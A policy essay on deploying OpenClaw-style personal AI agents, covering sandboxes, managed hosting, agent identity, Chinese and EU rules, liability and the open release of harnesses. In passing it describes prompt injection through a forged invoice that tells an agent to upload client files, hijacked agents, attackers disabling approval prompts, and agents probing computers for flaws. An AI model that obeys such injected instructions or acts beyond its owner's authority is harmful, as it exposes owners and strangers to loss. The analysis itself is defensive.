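The 2% may be too low, because beginners will go to a forum to learn how to disable a sandbox that breaks an ordinary task. If half of them disabled it, the gain would shrink to 45 points, which is still larger than the gain for experts. OpenAI also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less controlled alternatives. A good default sandbox therefore has to let common tasks succeed.

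Some protections need almost no expertise. For example, an owner who pays the model provider in advance, with no credit card attached, can't lose more than the balance if the agent gets stuck in a loop. The agent may stop halfway through a job when the money runs out, but the owner will understand why.

### A tool for people who can't secure an agent themselves

Aegis4All, an add-on built by the research team that recommends prepaid billing, checks an OpenClaw installation and guides the user through repairs. The team tested it with ten people who had no background in computing. All ten completed the scan, six made all the recommended repairs, and the other four made some. The average security score rose from 67.75 to 83.30 out of 100.

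The score comes from Aegis4All's own checklist, so the increase shows that people completed checklist items, not that attacks would fail. The study also had no comparison group using ordinary instructions. Part of the tool adds rules to files the model reads, and IMDA warns against relying on such rules for high-stakes actions. In a separate trial on two computers, the tool didn't move the agent to a less privileged account because doing so would have shut the agent down. A beginner would have to do this important step by hand.

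Six of the seven people who understood the written guides made every repair, while none of the three who found them confusing did. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that plainer instructions would help more than additional checks. The findings also favour software that needs no instructions, because participants rated their confidence in configuring an agent at only 2.9 out of 5 even after the exercise.

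### Hardened versions

NemoClaw, which Nvidia offers for OpenClaw, applies many limits during installation. It creates a sandbox, restricts where the agent can write files and sends all requests to the model through a controlled gateway (NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026)). Users get these protections even if they didn't know they were missing.

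The agent can initially contact only a short list of services, including Nvidia's and Anthropic's models, GitHub, Telegram and ClawHub. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), any other destination needs the operator's approval. If a forged invoice contained instructions to upload client files to an unknown server, the upload would wait for the studio owner's decision. The agent's first visit to the printer's website would also need her approval, so she would have to tell the two addresses apart. She would still have to choose add-ons carefully, because the agent can reach ClawHub without approval.

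### Managed hosting

Managed hosting moves these decisions to an institution. The United Nations University (UNU) runs OpenClaw for its users, who sign in with an existing account and get a working agent in about a minute. According to UNU's *Multi-User OpenClaw*, each person has separate storage, computing and passwords. The agent has no administrator rights and can contact only approved services. The system detects and reverses any change to the security settings. UNU did not change OpenClaw's code, so it can install updates without rewriting its protections.

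These separate workspaces matter because OpenClaw was designed for one person. Version 2.0 added shared sessions, but its developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary, according to Help Net Security. The university checks the separation between users with 93 automated tests.

Managed hosting can also be cheap. The university's infrastructure for 300 to 400 registered users costs less than $450 a month, or at most $1.50 per user. The cost is low because most users are inactive at any given time and their workspaces shut down after 30 minutes. The figure may not include the standard models, which the university runs on its own machines. Users who want better models supply their own access keys.

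Users can connect Slack, Telegram and GitHub to their workspaces, so a hijacked agent could post a false message to colleagues, and creating a new workspace wouldn't remove it. UNU says the worst outcome is some bad files that it can delete and replace within a minute, but that is true only of an empty workspace. The university also says its default isolation is meant for an organisation's own staff, and that hosting strangers who don't trust each other would require stronger isolation.

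A newcomer who uses managed hosting instead of self-hosting gets limits on the agent that someone else has tested, but must trust the hosting institution with their data and accept its list of approved services. The institution still has to decide which accounts each agent may use. OpenAI combines sandboxes, automatic review, agent identities and monitoring for the persistent agents it runs itself, which suggests that good hosting takes a lot of work. For someone without an employer to provide managed hosting, the nearest equivalent is a commercial agent whose maker sets the limits.

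### Agent identifiers

A stranger harmed by an agent often has no way to find out whose agent it was. An agent identifier is a credential that links an agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. An employer can issue one for an agent used inside the company. OpenAI recommends giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's and recording who started each task, so that the company can trace a payment back to a person.

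Tracing agents between strangers requires an issuer that both sides trust. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. An approved institution checks the owner's identity and signs a digital credential to confirm it.
2. The owner registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The entry links the agent to its verified owner and contains a digital fingerprint of its code.
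3. The agent checks the owner's biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint, before it accepts orders.
4. When the agent contacts a shop, it proves that it is running the registered code and that its owner has permitted this kind of action.

The shop can verify the proofs without learning the owner's name. A victim would presumably have to ask the institution that checked the owner's identity, or a court, to reveal the name.

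Lin and colleagues argue that when an agent has no traceable owner, people must either "downgrade" it to a tool that needs confirmation at every step or accept the risk of abuse. A website could let an unidentified agent compare prices but require a human to confirm each purchase. That would give honest deployers a reason to register, but only if enough websites did the same.

Frequent updates would be a practical problem. Each one would change the code's fingerprint, so owners would probably have to register again every time, and OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates by late April. As with identity checks on model access, a hijacked agent would still pass, because a hostile email doesn't change the program's code. Anyone tracing the agent would then identify the studio owner, who was herself a victim.

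### What a self-hosting deployer can switch off

Anyone who hosts their own agent can remove its sandbox, approve everything in advance, delete its logs and install add-ons from anywhere. The people who attacked Thailand's finance ministry ran Hermes with its approval prompts turned off. Controls in the software therefore protect careless deployers but barely restrain malicious ones. Managed hosting is harder to tamper with, but criminals have no reason to use it.

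Controls that somebody else operates are more durable. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it should prevent, such as having the payment system enforce a spending threshold. If the studio owner's bank caps transfers from the agent's account at $2,000, the cap still works when her sandbox is off and her add-ons are malicious. But it protects only her money. If an attacker's agent tries to break into a stranger's computer, the stranger has to rely on their own defences.

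## Laws and official rules on who may deploy and with what duties

Deployers cannot switch off legal rules as they can a sandbox, but the rules help only if they apply to the deployer and somebody can enforce them. Governments can demand precautions before an agent runs, or let anyone run one and make the deployer pay for any harm. China and the European Union require precautions mainly from organisations, so private individuals who deploy agents are mostly subject to ordinary compensation law.

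### Warnings and subsidies in China

In March 2026, Chinese authorities treated OpenClaw very differently depending on who wanted to use it. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. Several also had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The story relies on unnamed sources, and without the text of the notices, it is unclear whether they amounted to a ban or allowed exceptions.

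The documents officials published are milder. On 8 March the industry ministry warned that some OpenClaw installations had high-risk settings, and advised organisations and individuals to close unnecessary public access points and strengthen authentication. City News Service's *Shenzhen District Proposes Policy to Boost OpenClaw and OPC Development* (2026) reports this alert and a draft policy that Shenzhen's Longgang district had opened to public comment. Longgang proposed "Lobster Service Zones", where firms would install OpenClaw for free with government subsidies.

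The draft also supports one-person companies, in which the founder uses AI for work that employees would otherwise do. *China’s OpenClaw boom* lists subsidies of up to 40% of the investment in an agent project and equity investments of up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. A state-backed supercomputing platform offered every OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens for two weeks.

The warnings and the subsidies may not conflict. An agent on a bank employee's computer might reach thousands of customers' records, while a one-person company mostly risks its own data and that of a few clients. Shenzhen's Futian district uses a system based on OpenClaw to review seven types of document for health permit changes and give staff an opinion within minutes. In China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), the supplier's chief scientist says the system runs on a government network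 with existing cloud security. That setup is also easier to supervise than a copy an employee installs alone. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, a translation of earlier Chinese rules, shows that the central government already wanted local offices to use the same AI systems as their superiors.

The free installations are harder to defend on safety grounds. A firm that earns a subsidy for each installation has a reason to work quickly, and a beginner may leave with an agent whose settings they have never seen. Longgang could reduce this risk by paying only for installations with the sandbox turned on.

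### The May 2026 Opinions

On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued their Implementation Opinions, China's first national policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full English translation. The three agencies want to promote agents as well as control them, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 areas where they encourage the use of agents. The Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents the policy as a step towards the government's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027.

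Under the Opinions, some decisions belong only to the user, some need the user's authorisation, and the agent may make the rest alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent does by itself and the final say over it. For example, the studio owner who asked OpenClaw to pay her printer might make every payment herself, authorise replies to suppliers, and let the agent sort invoices. But the agencies have not said which actions belong in which group. The final say also does little to protect a user who learns of a payment after the money has gone.

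The level of official control depends on the sector and the possible impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit. They can require companies to file details of an agent with the government, test it, and recall it if it proves unsafe. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting, and rules made by platforms and industry bodies. A hospital's agent for patients would probably get the stricter treatment, and a retiree's mail agent would probably get the lighter one.

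Sorting agents by use does not identify intent, a weakness shared by most of the risk schemes described earlier. Recall also works only if a company controls the product. Tencent could withdraw its WorkBuddy assistant, but nobody can withdraw a copy of OpenClaw that is already on a laptop. The project can publish a repaired version, but the owner might not install it.

### Which Chinese rules bind

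On 1 July TC260, China's national committee for information security standards, issued guidelines for organisations that deploy agents. It had consulted on them from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that an organisation should assess an agent's security before using it, fix weak settings before deployment, and limit its permissions throughout. When it stops using the agent, it should securely erase all the agent's data, which in a hospital could include old patient conversations.

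These steps are probably not legally binding by themselves, although MLex calls them requirements. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft in its practice guide series, describes the series as technical documents that offer guidance. If the July guidelines have the same status, an organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring them. A court could still treat them as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

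| Document (2026) | Whom it concerns | Probable legal force |
|---|---|---|
| March notices, known from unnamed sources | State agencies, state firms and large banks | An instruction from superiors, of unknown strictness |
| Industry ministry's alert, March | Organisations and individuals | Advice |
| Longgang's draft, March | Companies and installers | None as a draft; it offers money and support |
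| Implementation Opinions, May | Mainly regulators and industry | Government policy, which regulators must turn into specific rules |
| TC260's guidelines, July | Organisations that deploy agents | Guidance |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, September | Courts | Directions on applying existing laws, which do bind |
| Industry pact, November | The organisations that joined | Voluntary |

The pact in the last row is the kind of self-regulation the Opinions encourage. The pact's 20 founders include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Their promises include better security and ways to verify agents. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a related national standard that gives agents digital identities, an official counterpart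 to the agent identifiers described earlier.

In April, the industry alliance AIIA (2026) published a guide to OpenClaw and similar agents for individuals as well as companies, including a checklist from installation to removal. None of these documents requires a private person to get permission before running an agent. That could change, because the State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster progress on AI legislation, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

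### Deployers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its most demanding duties for deployers don't apply yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

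Once the rules apply, a company that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants will have to follow the supplier's instructions, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. It will also have to assign trained people to oversee the system and tell its workers before using it on them. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* also lists a data protection assessment and, for some deployers, registration in an EU database. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they think the system poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and tell the supplier.

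These duties fit a finished product better than a general agent. OpenClaw comes with no instructions for screening applicants, because its developers don't sell it for that purpose. An employer who sets it up to rank candidates may therefore count as the provider of a new high-risk system under Article 25. Providers have heavier duties, such as technical documentation and a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A small business could take on a provider's duties, perhaps without realising it, by typing a few sentences of instructions.

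Most agents will face far lighter rules. The studio owner counts as a deployer because she uses the agent for work, but paying a printer is not a high-risk use. A hospital's agent is high-risk if it sorts emergency patients by urgency, but is unlikely to be if it books appointments.

### When a private person runs the agent

The Act defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, unless the use is for "a personal non-professional activity" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The scope rules in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempt people whose use is purely personal. The word "purely" matters to freelancers, because someone whose agent handles both family mail and client invoices probably counts as a deployer for at least the client work.

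The Act separately exempts free and open-source software unless somebody puts it on the market or into service as a high-risk system, or it involves a banned practice or one of the transparency duties, such as making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. Suppose a retiree in France runs OpenClaw at home with an open-weight model.

| Party | Duties under the AI Act for this installation |
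|---|---|
| The retiree | None as a deployer, because the use is personal |
| The OpenClaw project | Few or none, because it gives away general-purpose software |
| Authors of free add-ons | Usually few or none, for the same reason |
| The model's developer | Duties about the model itself, such as assessing serious risks if it is among the most capable, but none about the retiree's mailbox |

So nobody has a duty under the Act to make this agent safe. The exemption is easy to justify when a private person's AI affects only that person, but harder when the software writes to strangers and changes bookings. The Act's drafters acknowledged that a system may affect people other than its deployer in a passage quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 13 Deployer*, right after the exclusion of personal use.

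Governments have good reasons not to supervise how households use AI agents. Inspecting people's computers would be intrusive, and few people would read a compliance manual before using an agent for a task like sorting mail. But official advice often leaves out households too. NCSC's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the New Zealand edition of joint guidance from several governments, is for organisations. So is Singapore's voluntary framework, although the regulator's separate advice on OpenClaw also addresses individuals.

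### Paying for harm afterwards

Other laws still apply to the retiree. Under negligence law, a victim can usually claim compensation by proving that the deployer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss the law compensates. No regulator has to approve the agent first, so harmless uses require no paperwork.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under it, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that turning on an agent's sandbox takes $15 worth of someone's time and cuts the yearly chance of a $10,000 loss to a stranger from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is 0.015 × $10,000 = $150, so leaving the sandbox off would be careless.

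An Australian named Andrew had an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. To win a negligence claim, the stranger would have to show that a reasonable person in Andrew's position would have foreseen this and taken precautions. The loss was one gym class, worth far less than a lawsuit would cost. Many of the harms agents cause are purely financial, and American courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases, even large ones, unless the two sides had some special relationship.

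In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, Assembly Bill 316, has been in force since January 2026 and covers private users as well as companies. Andrew could not have used this defence if he had been sued there.

California's rule doesn't automatically make Andrew liable, however. The victim must still prove the claim, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. Andrew could say that he expected the agent to ask the gym politely. As similar incidents become widely known, that argument will be weaker for the next person who makes such a request. The rule's main effect may be to stop deployers and developers from blaming the software when no person accepts responsibility.

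Chinese courts treat an AI's autonomy differently from Californian courts. The opinion published with the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) requires judges to apply ordinary fault-based liability unless a law provides otherwise. To decide who was at fault, they consider how autonomous the AI was, what its developer could have done to prevent the harm, and how well the user could foresee and control it. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that, according to official commentary on the opinion, developers and providers should take more care, relative to users, as autonomy increases. A beginner in China might therefore bear less blame than the company that sold them a highly autonomous agent. The difference from California is limited, because defendants there can still use evidence of the agent's autonomy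 to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Strict liability would go further and make deployers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. It would help victims of a hijacked agent, who may be unable to prove what settings the deployer used. Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* opposes it, arguing that calling an activity high-risk isn't enough to justify liability without fault and that courts should examine what each party did. This argument is convincing when someone uses an agent to sort their own mail, but weaker when someone gives an unsupervised agent the power to change other people's systems, because the deployer alone chose that risk.

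A victim could also sue the people who wrote the software, but developers who give their software away often avoid liability. China's courts can find that someone who gives away open-source code is not liable if they publicly explained its functions and safety risks, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, let victims claim for defective software without proving fault, but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi objects to such special treatment and compares it to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits, since a gift can injure people as badly as a product on sale. Even without these exemptions, a claim against volunteers may produce little money.

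### Deployers who can't pay or can't be found

Compensation encourages care only if people expect to pay it. In the sandbox example, a careless deployer would pay an average of $200 a year (2% × $10,000), while one who takes reasonable care owes nothing, even if an accident happens.

| Invented deployer | Most they could pay | Chance a victim identifies them | Expected bill if careless |
|---|---|---|---|
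| Has savings and is easy to find | $10,000 | 100% | $200 |
| Has little money and is easy to find | $2,000 | 100% | $40 |
| Has little money and is hard to find | $2,000 | 20% | $8 |

The deployers in the top two rows would spend $15 on the sandbox out of self-interest alone, but the one in the bottom row would not. If the same protection cost $100, it would still be worth buying because it prevents $150 of expected harm, but only the deployer with savings would pay for it. The example overstates how well liability works because it assumes that everyone knows the odds and that every identified deployer gets sued. Beginners probably don't know the odds or the law.

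California's rule about autonomy helps victims only once they have someone to sue, and finding the deployer can be the harder problem. The state lets a victim sue an unknown person under a placeholder name and then seek a court order for records that might identify the person. This works best when a model provider or host has an account on file. Someone running an open-weight model at home leaves fewer records, and a criminal can use stolen accounts or servers abroad.

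### Insurance and licences

Insurance can help cover harm caused by deployers who can't pay for it themselves. If one private deployer in 1,000 caused $20,000 of harm to others each year, the average annual cost would be $20 per deployer, plus the insurer's expenses. An insurer could also charge less for an agent with a sandbox and approval prompts, which would give deployers a reason to add these controls before anything went wrong.

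Those figures are invented, and insurers have little real data to replace them. Researchers have counted exposed OpenClaw installations, but nobody has measured how much money victims lost. Some insurers are cutting back their coverage of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies. Liability policies also normally exclude harm that the customer intended, so they would not cover a customer's deliberate attack.

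Careless people are also the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. Governments make insurance compulsory for cars, and can check that owners have it because cars are registered. Each EU country also has a body that compensates victims of uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents, paid for by a small levy on model providers and hosting companies, is the only option here that could compensate a victim when nobody finds the deployer. However, claims would need proof that an agent caused the loss, careful users would subsidise careless ones, and people running open-weight models at home would contribute nothing.

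A licence would act earlier, by requiring deployers to show competence before they start. Beginners might learn what a sandbox is in order to qualify. But a licence would probably not have prevented the accidents of Summer Yue, the AI security researcher who lost control of her inbox, or Chris Boyd, the engineer whose agent sent hundreds of messages, since both would presumably have passed. Criminals wouldn't apply for a licence, so enforcing the rule would mean refusing service to anyone without one. Model providers can do this, as access tiers for cybersecurity already show, but a check in a downloaded program is unreliable because the user can remove it. Requiring every retiree to pass an exam before using an agent to sort email would also take a great deal of time for a small gain in safety.

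### Drones as a precedent

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem when cheap drones let people without pilot training fly aircraft near others. The EU's 2019 drone regulation bases duties on the risk of the flight.

| Category | Typical flight | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, within sight and no higher than 120 metres | No permission in advance, but registration and an online test for most drones of 250 grams or more |
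| Specific | A flight beyond the pilot's sight | Usually permission based on a risk assessment |
| Certified | Carrying passengers | Certification of the aircraft and operator, and a licensed pilot where one is needed |

EU drone rules apply the same categories to hobbyists and professionals, with no general exemption for personal use. A private person with a heavy drone can injure a passer-by as easily as a company can. This is the feature of the drone rules most worth copying, since the AI Act generally exempts personal use. EU law also requires third-party insurance for drones of 20 kg or more, and many member states require it for lighter ones.

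A comparable system for agents would base duties on an agent's reach instead of weight. An agent that only reads its owner's calendar might carry no duties. If an agent can message strangers or spend money, its owner might have to take a short online lesson and be traceable by a victim. An agent that probes computers belonging to others might need advance permission, with evidence that the computers' owners agreed.

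The comparison with drones has limits. A drone's weight hardly changes after purchase, while a user can extend an agent's reach with one click on "allow always". Police can see a drone and sometimes follow it back to its pilot, but a stranger who receives an agent's message may not know an agent sent it. Drones also come from factories, where regulators can check them before sale, whereas anyone can copy free software across a border in seconds.

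Drone rules suggest that duties for agents would be easiest to enforce on the companies that supply them. Drone makers must build in some safety features, and many models must broadcast an identification signal in flight. Companies that sell agents, host them or package OpenClaw for beginners could have similar duties, such as turning on a sandbox, holding payments for approval and keeping a record of who is responsible. A retiree using such a product would be safer without having to comply with anything. These rules would not cover someone who downloads the parts and assembles an agent alone, but that person would still be liable for careless harm if a victim could find them.

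## Whether agent software should be released openly

Product rules can make a packaged agent safer, but they don't apply to someone who downloads free software and assembles an agent at home. Developers could keep that software private, release it in stages, or publish it with safer settings. They decide separately whether to publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), a harness or an add-on, though people often debate this as one choice between open and closed AI. Some of these releases are much harder to undo than others.

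### What a developer can take back

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), calls the release of a model's weights irreversible. A developer can ask websites to stop offering the file, but it can't delete the copies people already have, which they can share and modify. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain (2026), cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs.

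Nobody can recall an agent harness from people's computers, but a harness needs constant upkeep. OpenClaw shipped 106 releases in 230 days before pausing to prepare version 2.0. Later versions can repair flaws and change the default settings for everyone who updates. A criminal can keep an old version or edit the code, but the harness still needs a model to work, and if that model is closed, its provider can cut off access.

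Add-ons are the easiest to withdraw, because a store can remove one in minutes. But the publisher may upload the same code again under another name, and copies people have already installed may keep working.

| Released part | Can the developer correct copies already in use? | Who else can limit their use |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | A hosting company, if the user rents a server |
| Harness | Yes, for people who install updates | The model provider, if the model is closed |
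| Add-on | Only if the harness can update or disable it | The store and the harness |

Publishing weights therefore calls for more caution than publishing a harness, which leaves a closed model's provider able to intervene.

### How ideas about release developed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the other three in May, August and November and studied the risks between releases, an approach the paper calls staged release.

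During those nine months OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but little sign that anyone had succeeded. Students at two universities independently rebuilt the model, and one group published its version. The delay gave OpenAI time to study the model, but the company could not have kept the technology private for long.

The same report warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse a model, and compared this to LOIC, a simple program for flooding websites with traffic. GPT-2 had no such interface when it came out, but OpenClaw and its installers now provide one for far stronger models.

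*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them a copy. The developer can then watch for misuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The paper argues that withholding part of the software works badly by comparison, and gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. This made the release useless to people who couldn't replace that code, but didn't stop others from finding a substitute online and using the full chatbot, including its offensive output.

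Publishing a model while withholding a harness would similarly stop people who lack expertise, whatever their intentions, but hardly hinder those who have it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists four levels of access between fully closed and fully open: staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, and downloadable. A developer may not be able to stay at the level it chooses. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

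People may also be unable to use something that is freely available. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at home required at least $200,000 of graphics chips. They point out that good interfaces help people without technical training, including those with malicious intent. By this reasoning, although OpenClaw's code became public in late 2025, most beginners gained practical access only in 2026, when somebody offered them a simple installer.

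### The marginal risk of a harness

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the danger of a release depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. They designed a six-step test to assess this risk for model weights, but it also works for a harness.

1. **Name the threat.** Suppose someone uses a newly published harness to break into poorly protected computers. The attacker could be an expert or a novice, and the answer differs between them.
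2. **Describe the existing risk.** Free harnesses such as OpenHands and SWE-agent are already available, and a basic one is easy to write. TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained* reports that Steinberger finished his first prototype in an hour. It was only a script that passed WhatsApp messages to Claude, but adding a simple loop would not take an expert long. Withholding a harness would delay such a person by days at most.
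3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software updates and required logins stop many attacks, whichever harness the attacker uses. Closed models also refuse some requests.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** A better harness can make the same model a better attacker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSage*, tested a harness that lets the model create its own tools and helper agents. With GPT-5 at medium effort, it reproduced 60.2% of 1,507 known software flaws. OpenHands managed 39.4% with the same model at high effort, or about 310 fewer flaws.
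5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** They can use the same harness to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Safety features in the harness don't help here, because an attacker will remove them.
6. **State the assumptions.** The added risk stays small only while similar harnesses are free and the best models for cyberattacks remain closed.

The fourth step is the hardest to judge. OpenSage comes with tools built for analysing programs, so its result shows what a specialised harness can do, and reproducing a flaw in a laboratory is easier than breaking into a defended network. RAND's re-test suggests that a finished harness can do nearly all the work for a novice. But a novice gains far more from the first free harness than from later ones, so publishing another similar one today adds little.

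The answer can also change quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for automated vulnerability detection as low, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at it. Two years later, an attacker used Hermes Agent and a DeepSeek model to search for vulnerable systems autonomously. The attempt failed, but it shows why developers should repeat the test before each major release.

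### Careless deployers in the calculation

Kapoor and colleagues limit their test to intentional misuse, and they say it doesn't weigh benefits against risks. For a program like OpenClaw, considering only intentional misuse leaves out the people most likely to cause harm by accident. *Agents Unleashed* attributes OpenClaw's early security problems to a combination of open-ended design, insecure design and inexperienced users.

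Openly releasing a new agent harness can even reduce the risk from careless deployers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 beginners want an agent, and that 60% of installations are insecure when the default settings are poor, compared with 10% when they are good. If the new harness stays private, 60,000 beginners will use an existing free one with poor defaults, which leaves 36,000 insecure installations, and the other 40,000 will go without. If the new harness is released with good defaults and all 100,000 use it, 10,000 installations will be insecure.

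| Invented scenario | Insecure installations |
|---|---|
| The new harness stays private | 36,000 |
| Released with poor defaults | 60,000 |
| Released with good defaults, and all 100,000 use it | 10,000 |
| Released with good defaults, but only the 40,000 newcomers use it | 40,000 |

Releasing the harness with poor defaults adds 24,000 insecure installations. Releasing it with good defaults can reduce the number by up to 26,000, because people switch from a less secure program. The total number of insecure installations falls below 36,000 once more than about 13% of the existing harness's 60,000 users switch.

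The software's default settings can affect the number of accidents more than the decision to publish it does. A developer who considers only malicious users could conclude that the release is nearly harmless and overlook accidents, its largest effect.

### What developers have said and done

Early in 2026 Steinberger told CNBC that OpenClaw was a free hobby project that needed careful configuration. "It's not meant for non-technical users," he wrote in an email quoted by TechTarget, adding that the team was still working to make it suitable for them. By the end of August, version 2.0 had made installation much easier.

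The simpler installer is hard to reconcile with the earlier warning, because the software had improved but was still not safe for beginners. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, notes that the new version stores passwords and keys unencrypted. In *Who is OpenClaw for?*, the blogger uzyn had already complained that the one-line install command hides the real work, such as managing a permanently running program and checking add-ons. He liked the guided set-up but thought it covered only the bare minimum.

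According to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger defended the project's record by arguing that one widely reported flaw could hurt only people who went against the recommended set-up by exposing their gateway's password token. This is a fair reply for someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop and leaves the settings unchanged, but it is less reassuring because many early users put their gateways on the internet.

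Businesses are getting stricter protection than private users. In September, Lin announced a free edition of OpenClaw for organisations, then still being piloted, with firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, detailed permissions, and automatic review by a model (*OpenClaw Enterprise*, 2026). Lin writes that most IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw by default, and that organisations had asked for stronger security before they would adopt them. A company's security staff can refuse to install a product until it improves, but a beginner may not know which protections to ask for.

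Open code also lets others remove a barrier the developer left in place. In February the founder of AI.com promised a version of OpenClaw with better security that anyone could use "without any technical skills". Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware because customers could only reserve a name. But Tencent and others released simple versions within weeks, so Steinberger could not control who used his code by issuing a warning.

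Some researchers explicitly want to widen access. Li, Wang and colleagues expect OpenSage's main social effect to come from "lowering the engineering barrier" to building capable agents. They also stress the need for safeguards, audits and organisational policies, but leave these to whoever deploys the agents. Hobbyists probably won't have a policy for this, though an organisation may.

### The case for open release

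Open code lets outsiders check a developer's claims. It also let an independent analyst correct SecurityScorecard's claim about OpenClaw's default settings. If a product is closed, only the company that makes it can settle such a dispute by checking the code.

Inspection also leads to repairs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of an OpenAI programme and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). One recurring problem was that permissions did not carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps. The developers fixed everything that needed action. The audit is limited evidence for openness, because a company can also hire auditors to examine private code. But when code is open, anyone can inspect it without the developer's permission, and other projects can learn from what they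 find.

The argument for open release closest to OpenClaw's own purpose is independence from large companies. Fortune reports that Steinberger designed it to run on people's own hardware and keep its memories in simple text files, instead of locking personal data in a company's cloud. A user who dislikes a provider's prices or rules can switch to another model and keep the agent's memory. Kapoor and colleagues make a related argument about open models, saying that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, and that a flaw in one dominant model can affect every product built on it.

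OpenClaw is only partly independent, since most private users still have to buy access to a strong model. Some critics also accused Steinberger of selling out when he joined OpenAI. But the licence protects users better than his promises do, because some of the 933 contributors to version 2.0 could continue from the existing code if the foundation changed direction.

### Security tools that serve both sides

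Defenders can benefit from open agents too. Security testers have long used Metasploit, a free program for attacking computers, to find weaknesses in systems they have permission to test. Criminals can download the same program. Agents built for security work have the same two uses. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 113 such systems and found that 60 had abilities that were directly offensive or could serve either attackers or defenders.

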